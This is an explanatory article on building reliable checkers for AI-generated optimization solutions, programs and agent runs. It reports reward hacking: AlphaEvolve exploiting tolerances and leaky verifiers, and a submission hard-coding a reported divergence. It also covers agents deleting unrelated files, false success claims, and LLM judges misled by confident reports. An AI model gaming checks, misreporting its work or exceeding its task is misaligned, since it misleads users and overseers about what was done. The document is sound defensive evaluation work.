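If a condition uses "less than" instead of "at most", adding a tolerance makes the checker accept values equal to the limit, which the condition was meant to exclude. For whole numbers, the evaluator can restate the condition, since "fewer than 5 trucks" means "at most 4". For continuous quantities, the checker can subtract the tolerance from the limit, so that a value must fall below the limit by a small margin.

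A classic puzzle asks how far a stack of $n$ blocks can lean over the edge of a table without falling. Stability requires strict inequalities. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzle to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an evaluator scores each version. The scoring program required the center of mass of the whole stack to lie inside the table's edge by more than a small tolerance. AlphaEvolve's program met this condition by placing the stack two tolerances short of the limit.

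When checking the balance of the upper blocks, however, the scoring program added the tolerance instead of subtracting it. AlphaEvolve's program put the center of mass of each upper part exactly above the edge of the block below. The strict inequalities in the stated rules forbid this, but the scoring program accepted the stack. The mathematical answer doesn't change, because the greatest overhang is a limit that stable stacks can approach but not reach.

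### Packing 26 circles in a square

A tolerance matters most when several searches have reached almost the same result. One such problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If circle $i$ has center $(x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, the constraints are

$$\min(x_i,\ 1 - x_i,\ y_i,\ 1 - y_i) \ge r_i, \qquad D_{ij} \ge r_i + r_j,$$

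where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the centers of circles $i$ and $j$. The first condition keeps each circle inside the square, and the second keeps the circles from overlapping.

AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.63586276, using a checker with zero tolerance. ShinkaEvolve, a similar system from Sakana AI, then reported a higher sum, but its main run used a checker with a nonzero tolerance.

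Suppose the checker lets two circles overlap by $d$ and lets a circle cross the edge of the square by $d$. If we add $d/2$ to every radius in an exact packing, circles that touched now overlap by $d$, and circles that touched an edge cross it by $d/2$, so the packing still passes. With 26 circles, the sum of the radii grows by $26 \times d/2 = 13d$.

The unused $d/2$ at the edges is worth a little more. If you subtract $d/2$ from every radius in a packing that the lenient checker accepts, you get an exact packing of a square with sides $1 + d$. If $S$ is the best exact sum for the original square, the best sum that the lenient checker can accept is therefore

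$$(1 + d)S + 13d,$$

which is about $15.6d$ more than $S$. For a slack of $10^{-6}$ the gain is at most 0.0000156, and for $10^{-7}$ it is a tenth of that.

Published accounts disagree about the slack ShinkaEvolve used. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives it as $10^{-7}$. But Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), who ran the experiment, state in *ShinkaEvolve* that they used the checking script from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with a slack of $10^{-6}$. *ThetaEvolve* also gives $10^{-6}$ for OpenEvolve's script, so that value is almost certainly right. *ThetaEvolve* gives the resulting record as 2.635983283, which differs from the sum Lange and colleagues report. It is probably a misprint of 2.63598283, their value for an exact version of the packing.

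The table compares their results with AlphaEvolve's sum. A prompt from *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar system, gives that sum to more decimal places.

| Result | Sum of radii | Slack | Lead over AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.635862756 | None | – |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run with the exact check | 2.635977709 | None | 0.000114953 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run after shrinking | 2.635982839 | None | 0.000120083 |
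| ShinkaEvolve, main run as found | 2.635983099 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.000120343 |

ShinkaEvolve's improvement on AlphaEvolve is real, because the main run's lead is more than seven times the most that slack could have added, and both exact results confirm it. The two ShinkaEvolve runs are harder to compare. The sum found with slack is only 0.0000054 higher than the exact run's, and slack alone could explain that difference. The shrunk version settles the comparison because it is exact and still 0.0000051 ahead.

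ThetaEvolve's improvement on ShinkaEvolve is much smaller. Its headline sum of 2.63598308 is 0.00000024 above ShinkaEvolve's shrunk value. Lange and colleagues had reduced ShinkaEvolve's sum by 0.00000026 when they shrank the circles, so a more careful adjustment might have removed most of the difference. Wang, Su and colleagues note that the two packings look alike, and they may well be the same arrangement.

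ThetaEvolve also reached 2.6359857 under the lenient check, 0.0000026 above its headline sum. Adding $10^{-7}$ to each of the 26 radii would produce the same increase, so the gain probably came from the check's tolerance rather than a better packing.

Larger improvements don't raise these doubts. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) improved ten records for packings of 101 to 114 circles by 2.4% to 5.4%, using a checker with zero tolerance. Even the smallest gain is more than 2,000 times what a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ could provide.

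### Conditions tested only at some points

Some constraints apply at infinitely many points, such as the requirement that a warehouse's stock be non-negative at every moment. A checker that tests only some of the points can miss violations between them. For example, if a function $f$ must be non-negative from 0 to 1 and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, then $f(x) = -\sin^2(10\pi x)$ passes because it is zero at every tested point, although it is negative everywhere else and falls to −1 halfway between those points.

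Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited gaps in the checks on its answers. They use the term "leaky verifier" for a checker that tests a condition, such as positivity everywhere, only at separate points. In one problem, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score. If they tried the problem again, the researchers would allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, whose integrals a program can calculate exactly.

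Testing at separate points can overrate a solution in some problems but not in others. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to keep the largest value of a polynomial on a circle as small as possible. The largest value at the tested points can't exceed the true maximum, so the test could overrate a solution but not underrate it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with more points after the search. When they looked for a counterexample to a conjecture about polynomials, a single suitable point would have been enough, so testing only some points could make them miss a counterexample but not accept a false one.

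A checker can often cover the points between those it tests. If stock changes only when there is a delivery or a sale, testing it after each one covers every moment. If a function changes smoothly and its slope never exceeds $L$ in size, the checker can require a margin. When tested points are $h$ apart, every point between them is within $h/2$ of a tested one, so the function can fall at most $Lh/2$ below its value at that tested point. A value of at least $Lh/2$ at every tested point therefore proves that the function is never negative.

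### Shrinking a solution until it passes

The easiest way to remove slack from a packing is to shrink the circles. Lange and colleagues cut every radius by $10^{-8}$, after which their packing passed AlphaEvolve's exact check. Wang, Su and colleagues point out that cutting every radius by the whole tolerance of $10^{-6}$ always works. This lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026, and their best packings would still beat AlphaEvolve's. Sander's checker, which shares no code with the program that finds the packings, shrinks every solution slightly.

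A search can therefore use a lenient check and count only the exact result. Lange and colleagues recommend this because their search needed more attempts when it used the exact check throughout. Shrinking changes the decision variables, so an evaluator of language models should shrink every answer in the same way and score the adjusted plan. Shrinking can't give a packing an unfair advantage, because it only lowers the sum.

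Shrinking works for circles because smaller radii make every constraint easier to satisfy, but not every problem has a variable like this. In the kissing number problem, the goal is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, so the spheres can't be shrunk. According to Georgiev and colleagues, a search often leaves tiny overlaps, and if their total is below about $10^{-20}$, simple mathematical results can show that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

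### Rational and interval arithmetic

Even a checker with zero tolerance makes rounding errors if it uses floating point, so it could miss an overlap of about $10^{-17}$. Rational arithmetic avoids this by storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers. Every finite floating-point number is such a fraction, and adding or multiplying fractions involves no rounding. Most square roots aren't fractions, but the checker can avoid them by squaring both sides of the distance condition for circles. The following function gives an exact verdict and an exact sum.

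```python
from fractions import Fraction

def exact_sum(circles, n=26):
    c = [tuple(Fraction(v) for v in circle) for circle in circles]
    if len(c) != n:
        return None
    for i, (x, y, r) in enumerate(c):
        if not (0 < r <= x <= 1 - r and r <= y <= 1 - r):
            return None
        for u, v, s in c[:i]:
            if (x - u) ** 2 + (y - v) ** 2 < (r + s) ** 2:
                return None
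    return sum(r for _, _, r in c)
```

The evaluator also has to read decimals exactly. In Python, `Fraction("0.1")` is one tenth, but `Fraction(0.1)` is the nearest floating-point number, which is slightly larger. Calling the standard JSON reader with `parse_float=Fraction` converts decimals directly from the text. Then 0.1 and 0.2 exactly fill a capacity of 0.3, so the check needs no tolerance.

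Rational arithmetic is slower, and the fractions can become very long. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point checker that could accept wrong answers with a slower, more reliable rational one on a problem about where certain functions change sign. For most planning problems the extra time is trivial, because checking a plan with a few thousand numbers takes only a few thousand additions.

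Interval arithmetic handles functions whose values aren't fractions, and conditions that apply to a whole range. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outward, so the true value stays between them. For example, if $x$ is between 1 and 2 and $y$ is between 3 and 5, then $x + y$ is between 4 and 7. If the lower limit of $f$ over a range is positive, then $f$ is positive everywhere in that range.

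The limits can be much too wide. The function $x^2 - x + 0.3$ is never below 0.05, but evaluating it for all $x$ from 0 to 1 at once gives an interval from −0.7 to 1.3, because the method treats $x^2$ and $x$ as if they could vary independently. Dividing the range into 25 equal pieces makes the lower limit positive on every piece. The checker needs a third verdict, "undecided", for cases where the interval includes both allowed and forbidden values. It should then divide the range further or use more digits, and should not accept the solution while the verdict is undecided.

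### A certified bound on matrix multiplication

A result from August 2026 combines several of these methods. The usual way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations, and the best possible way takes about $n^\omega$, where $\omega$ is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Nobody knows the value of $\omega$, but Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered its upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

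They used an earlier theorem that turns the question into an optimization problem. Any feasible solution with objective value $\Omega$ proves that $\omega \le \Omega$, so the solution doesn't have to be optimal. With the settings they chose, the main constraint is

$$E + M\Omega \ge 8 \log_2 7.$$

The quantities $E$ and $M$ depend on a collection of probability distributions with nearly seven million adjustable parameters. A floating-point search, which AlphaEvolve helped improve, found good values for the parameters. But if rounding errors made $E$ or $M$ slightly too large, the constraint could appear to hold for an $\Omega$ that was too small, and the claimed bound would not follow.

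Dupont and colleagues therefore ran a separate check. They rounded the parameters to fractions and calculated everything that followed from them in rational arithmetic. Logarithms are generally not fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, in whichever direction makes the constraint harder to satisfy. On the right-hand side, for example, $\log_2 7$ (about 2.807355) has to be replaced with a slightly larger fraction. On the left-hand side, the replacements have to make $E$ and $M$ slightly too small. If the constraint still holds with these replacements, it also holds for the true values.

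One part of $E$ needed more work because it depends on a maximum that a program can only approximate. This maximum, $H^{\max}$, is the largest entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) among all distributions that share certain totals, called marginals. $E$ falls as $H^{\max}$ rises, so an approximation that is too high is safe, but one that is too low would overstate $E$.

The researchers obtained a safe value from a certificate. It contains a distribution $y$ with the required marginals and a set of numbers that would satisfy an equation exactly if $y$ had the maximum entropy. For an approximate $y$, the equation is off by at most some error $\varepsilon$, and they prove that

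$$H(y) \le H^{\max} \le H(y) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The lower limit holds because $y$ is one of the distributions that the maximum is taken over. The upper limit holds because entropy is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at $y$. Along that tangent, moving to another distribution with the same marginals adds at most $\varepsilon$ times the total change in the probabilities, which is never more than 2. The check then uses $H(y) + 2\varepsilon$ in place of the unknown maximum. A less accurate approximation gives a weaker bound on $\omega$, but never a false one. An ordinary tolerance would have ignored the approximation error.

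### Choosing and reporting a tolerance

The tolerance is separate from the threshold for counting a feasible plan as optimal, and an evaluator shouldn't use one to adjust the other.

1. Use exact arithmetic wherever the data allow it, and set the tolerance to zero. Whole numbers, prices in cents and yes-or-no decisions need no slack.
2. Where slack is necessary, base it on the expected error. If the prompt asks for three decimal places, each number can be off by 0.0005, so the sum of 20 such numbers can be off by 0.01. State the tolerance in the prompt if it could affect how the model answers.
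3. Calculate how much the tolerance could improve the objective. There is rarely a formula like the one for circles, but a solver can find the optimum again with every limit relaxed by the tolerance. In the small facility location problem, any capacity tolerance below 10 units changes nothing. At 10 units, f1 could serve all three customers for 280, which is less than the true optimum of 300.
4. Score the answers again with a tolerance ten times smaller and one ten times larger. If the ranking of the models changes, examine the answers responsible, and do not report a lead that is smaller than the possible gain from step 3.
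5. Publish the tolerance for each kind of constraint, whether it is absolute or relative, the type of arithmetic, and the largest violation in any accepted answer. For a claimed record, also publish the solution at full precision and its value after any adjustment that makes it exact, so that others can check it with their own program.

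## Grading programs and files: recompute what they report

When a model writes a program to solve an optimization problem, the program usually prints a score along with its solution. An evaluator should run the program, ignore the printed score, and check the solution as it would check a written plan. This also works for anything else the model produces that someone can inspect or run, such as a technical drawing or a circuit layout.

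*HeuriGym* (2025) is a benchmark of nine problems, including airline crew scheduling and protein design. It gives the model a problem description and an empty function that takes the paths of an input file and an output file. The model's program must run without errors and, within the time limit, write a solution in the required format that satisfies every constraint. A verifier checks the constraints and a separate evaluator computes the objective value, so infeasible solutions don't count toward the average quality.

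The benchmark reports yield, the share of instances with a feasible solution, and quality, the average ratio of an expert's cost to the program's cost on those instances, with each ratio capped at 1. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is higher than their product. For example, a program with a yield of 0.5 and a quality of 0.9 scores 0.64, while the product would be 0.45.

Unlike a written plan, a program can solve instances that the model has never seen, and its score should come from those. In *HeuriGym*, models revise their programs after seeing results on about five small instances per problem, but the final score comes from about 20 instances at least ten times as large. In *FrontierOR*, one system revised programs for 50 hard tasks using a single instance of each. On those instances, 96% of the solutions were feasible and no more than 1% worse than Gurobi's, compared with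 76% on four new instances per task. One program passed on the instance used to revise it but ran past the one-hour limit on all four new ones.

### When the printed value is wrong

Every checker in *FrontierOR* recomputes the objective from the decision variables that the program returns, and uses that value for scoring. The evaluator also measures the running time instead of relying on the program's own timing.

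The checker also compares the printed objective with the recomputed one and marks the solution invalid if they don't match. In one case, a program by DeepSeek-R1 reported −9,274.33 on a minimization task, but the checker calculated −8,385.74, so the reported value looked 10.6% better than the true one. The program was supposed to add a penalty for uncertainty, but it included a variable that could absorb the penalty without adding to the objective, and the solver used it.

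The mismatch showed that the program had optimized the wrong objective. But some mismatches are only printing errors, so it makes more sense to report them separately from the score, as with written answers. On another task, a program scored zero on all four test instances because its objective values were inconsistent, and the score doesn't show whether its plans were good.

### A fluid simulation without a grid

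Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, describe a more serious failure, in which the checker relied on a number from the submission. Their benchmark, ReviveBench, includes thirteen tasks in which an agent builds engineering software from a written specification. One task was to build a program for computational fluid dynamics, the numerical simulation of flowing liquids and gases.

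In an incompressible fluid, the flow into each small region must equal the flow out. The divergence measures any imbalance, so a sound simulation keeps it close to zero. The checker used the divergence that the submitted program reported, although it could have calculated the value from the simulated velocities.

One submission was a 134-line program with no grid, the set of points on which such software normally computes the flow. Instead, it evaluated exact solutions printed in the specification and hard-coded the reported divergence as zero. It missed full marks only because one output field had the wrong name. Liu and colleagues renamed that field in a copy of the program, without changing any calculation, and the copy passed every check, including three that they had considered exact.

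Liu and colleagues had previously claimed that those exact checks proved the agents had written genuine simulation methods, but they withdrew the claim. The three strongest models did write real solvers, of 477 to 1,560 lines, but the task didn't require them to. Liu and colleagues don't report a rebuilt check. They now interpret the task's scores only as evidence that a program works with the specified interface, and they don't claim that the agent behind the short program meant to cheat.

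They conclude that a checker should never grade a self-reported quantity and should recompute each diagnostic from the submitted artifact. They had already done so for a chip layout task, where the reported wire length must match the length calculated from the layout. The missing safeguard in the fluid task was one of 28 defects they found in their checkers.

Recomputing the divergence would have been necessary but probably not sufficient. The checker graded the divergence on a standard test flow called the Taylor–Green vortex. In two dimensions, its velocities at any moment are proportional to

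$$u = \sin x \cos y, \qquad v = -\cos x \sin y,$$

and its divergence is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial v}{\partial y} = \cos x \cos y - \cos x \cos y = 0.$$

A program that copies this formula therefore produces velocities with no divergence, and would pass a check that recomputes the divergence even though it simulates nothing. To test whether a program can solve the equations, the evaluator also needs flows whose solutions are not in the specification.

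### Recomputing from other files

For mechanical parts in the same benchmark, the checker measures the drawing itself, including the number and position of holes and the thinnest wall. For accounting software, it works in whole cents and tests the ledger after every document, so a one-cent discrepancy is a failure.

For logic circuits without memory, the checker connects the submitted circuit and the original design to the same inputs. A solver then looks for an input that makes their outputs differ. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent. This proof is much stronger evidence than agreement on a set of test inputs.

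### Programs that report the wrong result

In many benchmarks, the model writes a program that describes the problem to a solver such as Gurobi. The solver may find the right plan while the surrounding code reports something else. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies 83 kinds of error in such programs and the mathematical models behind them, including several that happen after the solver has finished.

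| What the program reports | How it happens | Effect of recomputing |
|---|---|---|
| A value with the wrong sign | It maximizes profit by minimizing negative profit, then prints the result unchanged | The plan gets its true profit |
| An old value | It builds a new model for each week but prints the total from an earlier one | The plan gets its true cost |
| The wrong decisions | It exports auxiliary variables or an earlier week's plan | The exported plan gets its true cost, but it isn't the plan the solver chose |

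In the third case, a low score is fair because the exported plan is the one a user would carry out.

Li and colleagues had experts examine 6,292 outputs from 13 models and found 675 with coding errors, where the program did not match the model's own formulation. More than half of these, 397, came from one small model, Qwen3-4B. The experts recorded only broad categories, so the data don't show how many programs printed a wrong objective.

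### Why the right objective value does not prove the program right

If the evaluator only wants a plan for one set of data, checking that plan is enough. But a firm may want to run the program every week with new demands and prices, so every constraint must be right, even those that don't affect today's answer. Many benchmarks test only whether the program's optimal value matches a reference.

Suppose a program for the small facility location problem applies the capacity limit to f1 and f3 but skips f2, which can hold 50 units. It still returns the correct plan and cost of 300. The missing constraint doesn't bind, because exceeding it by serving all 90 units from f2 would cost 60 + 270 = 330.

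Now suppose the cost per unit at f2 falls from 3 to 2. The true optimum is still 300, but the program sends all 90 units to f2, 40 more than its capacity, and reports a cost of 240.

A program can also contain a rule that the problem doesn't have. If it required f3 to be open, it would still find the optimal plan for the original data, which uses f3. But it would reject the feasible plan that opens f1 and f2 and costs 360, which might be the best plan with other prices.

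Of the outputs Li and colleagues examined, 4,788 matched the reference value, but 580 of these (12.1%) still had an error in the formulation or the code. The rate varied widely between models. Here are the rates for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Matched the reference value | Fully correct | Matches that contained an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
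| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |

SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B had the highest match rate of all 13 models but came seventh in the share of fully correct outputs. Its developers trained it with feedback from running its programs in a solver, which may have taught it to get the value right without getting every constraint right.

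These figures probably overstate the problem for the best current models. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have made too few errors on these fairly easy problems. They expect such models to still make structural errors on harder problems.

Language models can inspect the code instead, but they aren't reliable enough to replace testing. OptArgus, a group of language model agents built for this purpose, raised false alarms on 14.7% of 484 correct programs. Its first diagnosis identified the exact type of error in 40.3% of 1,266 programs with one planted error each.

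Running the program on several sets of data takes little compute and catches many missing constraints, as long as each constraint binds in at least one set. In the example, an evaluator would have to make f2 cheap enough to be worth overloading.

### Constraint injection

A more direct test checks whether the program's constraints allow a given plan. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint injection and applies it to vehicle routing problems. The method keeps the program's own constraints, replaces its objective with a constant, and adds conditions that fix the routes to a chosen plan. The solver then only determines whether that plan is feasible.

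For the facility location problem, the test takes a few lines of Python with Gurobi.

```python
def allows(build_model, data, plan):
    model, x = build_model(data)   # the generated constraints
    model.setObjective(0)
    for (customer, facility), var in x.items():
        model.addConstr(var == int(plan[customer] == facility))
    model.optimize()
    return model.Status == GRB.OPTIMAL
```

Both faulty programs above return the correct optimum of 300, but injecting three plans exposes them.

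| Injected plan | Correct program | No capacity limit on f2 | Requires f3 to be open |
|---|---|---|---|
| f2 serves c2, f1 serves the rest | Allowed | Allowed | **Rejected** |
| f2 serves everyone | Rejected | **Allowed** | Rejected |
| f2 serves c2, f3 serves the rest | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

Each infeasible plan should break only one kind of constraint. If a plan exceeded the capacity of f2 and also broke the ban on using f2 and f3 together, a program that lacked the capacity limit could still reject the plan because of the ban.

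Luo and colleagues start from one feasible plan and change it differently for each kind of constraint. To test whether a program excludes routes that never visit the depot, they remove several customers from a route and join them in a closed loop.

Testing a capacity limit can require changing the data as well as the plan, because the original plan may leave so much spare capacity that moving one customer does not exceed the limit. In one example, moving a customer raises one truck's load from 14.5 to 18.0 and lowers another's from 16.1 to 12.6. With the capacity set to 17.48, both original loads fit but the new load of 18.0 does not.

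The added conditions must also prevent the solver from repairing the plan. If they fixed only the order of the customers, the solver could split an overloaded route between two trucks. For infeasible plans, Luo and colleagues therefore require the same truck to serve every customer on a route, without specifying which truck.

They used the test to train an 8-billion-parameter model, first to select training examples and then as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 700 routing problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

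| Training stage | Without injection | With injection | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 85.57% | 88.43% | 2.86 |
| After reinforcement learning | 89.00% | 93.00% | 4.00 |

The gains correspond to 20 and 28 problems. After reinforcement learning, the largest improvement was from 80.4% to 88.0%, on 250 problems taken from other benchmarks. The test worked best alongside the comparison of optimal values. When the researchers gave injection more weight than that comparison in the reward, the overall result fell from 93.00% to 90.71%.

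These results show that constraint injection is useful in training, but Luo and colleagues leave a constraint-by-constraint evaluation of the final outputs to future work, so the results don't show how often a finished program matches the optimum but fails the test.

The method also requires an expert to write a correct reference program and a way to break each kind of constraint, and the evaluator must know which variables in the generated program represent the plan. Testing with plans that break one constraint at a time may miss errors that appear only when several constraints interact. The test does not work for a program that searches for a plan without stating its constraints to a solver, so the evaluator has to test such a program on varied data instead.

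### Keeping the checker out of the program's reach

All these checks are reliable only if the graded program can't change them. If a grading script imports the submitted code and calls its solving function, that code runs in the same process as the checker and could replace the cost function or overwrite the reference values. This can happen by accident, for example if the program rescales the demands in memory and the checker then uses the altered numbers.

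The evaluator can prevent this by running the program and the checker separately.

1. Start the program in an isolated environment that contains a copy of the input but not the checker or the reference values. Make sure the output folder is empty, so that an old file can't count as a new answer.
2. Stop the program once it finishes or reaches the time limit, and copy out only the solution file.
3. Read that file as plain data, such as JSON. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens them.
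4. Run the checker elsewhere, with the original input.

*FrontierOR* runs each program in a container with one processor core and no network access, and withholds the checker and reference solutions from the model. In ReviveBench, the agent can't read the checker, its data or its pass thresholds. The checker also looks for forbidden software and records whether the agent modified existing tests or reached outside its workspace. Hiding a checker makes it harder to write a program that exploits its gaps, but the program could still alter the checker unless the two are kept separate.

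Constraint injection is harder to run separately from the program because it adds conditions to the program's own model. One solution is to have the program save its model in a standard file format such as MPS, which lists the variables, constraints and objective. The evaluator can then load the file in a clean environment, add the conditions and run a trusted solver.

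## Grading agents: compare the report with what changed

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by booking flights, editing records or repairing software. It often leaves no solution file for a checker to read, only a changed environment and a final message about the work. The checker can do the equivalent of recomputing the objective by copying the environment before and after the run and comparing the copies to find what the agent changed. These changes take the place of the decision variables, and the task's requirements are constraints on them.

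An agent's message will sometimes contradict the state of the environment. In *Veritas*, a system that writes checkers for agent tasks, if comparing the state before and after can settle a requirement, the record of the agent's messages and actions can't override that comparison. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) chose this rule because messages are the easiest evidence to fake, since an agent can say it cancelled something when it didn't.

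### A refund, row by row

Suppose a customer of an online shop has two orders. Order 1042, already delivered, contains a kettle for $45 and a lamp for $30. The shop is still packing order 1057. The customer asks an agent to return the kettle and refund the card used to pay for it. The agent ends by saying, "Your return is set up and $45 is on its way to your card." The database contains these values:

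| Record | Before | Required after | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1042, kettle | Delivered | Return started | Return started |
| Order 1042, lamp | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| Order 1042, refunds | None | $45 to card 4417 | None |
| Order 1057, status | Packing | Packing | Canceled |

The agent started the return but never issued the refund, and it canceled an order the customer hadn't mentioned. This is a false success, in which the agent says the task is done but the state of the environment shows it isn't.

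A short function finds both faults. It takes the two copies of the database and a list of the required changes, which here are the first and third rows.

```python
def compare(before, after, required, ignored=()):
    missing = [r for r in required if after.get(r) != required[r]]
    unwanted = [r for r in before.keys() | after.keys()
                if before.get(r) != after.get(r)
                and r not in required and r not in ignored]
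    return missing, unwanted
```

The run passes if both lists are empty, whatever the closing message says.

A new refund gets an unpredictable identifier, so the evaluator groups all refunds for an order into one record in the table. If the agent had paid the $45 twice, that record would contain two refunds and would not match. Looking up any one refund of $45 would have missed the duplicate. The `ignored` list is for values that change in every run, such as the time of the last login.

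Some tasks have several acceptable outcomes. If the customer asks for any flight under $300, the evaluator should check the price and date of whatever booking exists, not compare it with one expected booking. Every run also has to start from a fresh copy of the environment, or the changes one agent made will affect the next agent's score.

### Changes that should not have happened

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) grades web agents by what they changed. Each task lists the required changes and the data that must stay the same. For example, an agent that has to mark five unread invoice emails as read fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and one unrelated message.

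They ran 519 tasks on seven websites, once normally and once with an added difficulty, such as a slow network or a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. In 18% of the six agents' failures on the altered sites, the agent met every requirement but also changed something that had to stay the same. A checker that tested only for the required changes would have passed all of these runs, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 44.5% to about 59%.

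The comparison can only find changes in the parts of the environment that the evaluator copied. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that, given harmless requests, deleted unrelated files, wiped an old credentials backup or rewrote configuration the user had never mentioned. A copy of the project folder alone could miss all three, so for coding agents the evaluator should copy everything the agent has permission to change.

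### How often agents report success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts false successes in 9,876 published runs of eight models on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A run passes if the final database matches the one the task specifies, and 1,730 runs failed.

A program labeled the failures by searching each closing message for phrases that claim success, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for phrases that admit failure or hand over the case, such as "unable". It labeled a run a false success if the message only claimed success, and an honest failure if the message only admitted failure or handed over the case. If the message had both kinds of phrase, or neither, it labeled the run ambiguous. Advani checked 200 labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

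| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. Advani's text does not quite match the table. It gives the airline and retail rates as 45% to 48% in some places and 44% to 52% in others. The 616 false successes are 6.2% of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes varied across models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

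The phrase search doesn't test whether the statement it finds is false. If an agent correctly reports a refund but forgets to change an address, the run fails and the search counts the true report as a false success. This is probably not a large problem, since the hand check confirmed 92% of the false successes it covered.

The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer in that domain can also check the state, which makes a false claim easier to expose. Advani treats this link as a hypothesis, since only one domain works this way and it produced only 15 false successes.

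### What the 75.8% counts

Advani's second set of runs comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music. The agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the label doesn't depend on their phrasing. Of 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success".

Those 1,879 runs were selected from 8,190, all by models from around 2024. AppWorld's results cover four agent designs, two of which write "success" whenever they finish, regardless of the result. Advani left out these two designs, because their status contains no judgment, and another 3,120 runs that stopped without writing any status. If those 3,120 runs count as failures that made no claim of success, the rate falls to 1,425 of 4,999, or 28.5%. Including the two designs that always write "success" would raise it again.

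The 75.8% figure also excludes successful runs, so it is not the share of success claims that are false. The two rates can differ widely. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured both for agents that control robot arms. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, but only 26.0% of its completion claims were false, because most attempts succeeded. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 70.9% and 21.8%.

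An evaluator should publish both the share of success claims that are false and the share of failures reported as successes. A user who has just read "done" needs the first to judge how far to trust it. The second is better for comparing how agents report failure, because it depends less on how often they fail. Yin and colleagues give the first for six agents on their altered websites, where it ranged from 54% to 85%. Those sites were built to cause trouble, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use.

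### Why language models judged these runs badly

Many evaluators have a second language model, called a judge, read the transcript of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench with five different prompts. Each judge's answer became a score for how likely the run was to have failed.

The metric was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, which the agent never had, but the best score with it was only 0.632.

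The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. Three judges that Advani examined gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. The judges also recognized failure much more readily when the agent admitted it. In a comparison of false successes with honest failures, a judge that recognized both as failures would score about 0.5, but the judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30.

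Confident closing messages can't be the whole explanation. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and removing everything the agent wrote gave 0.605. Even then, the judges had to infer the final database from a long list of tool calls, which is much harder than reading the database directly.

Advani also reports that judges reached at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against them. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed the task, and it had failed in all 200 runs (100 false successes and 100 honest failures). A judge that got every run right would therefore score about 0.5.

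A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better than the judges on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. It could help someone choose which runs to inspect, but it isn't reliable enough to grade them.

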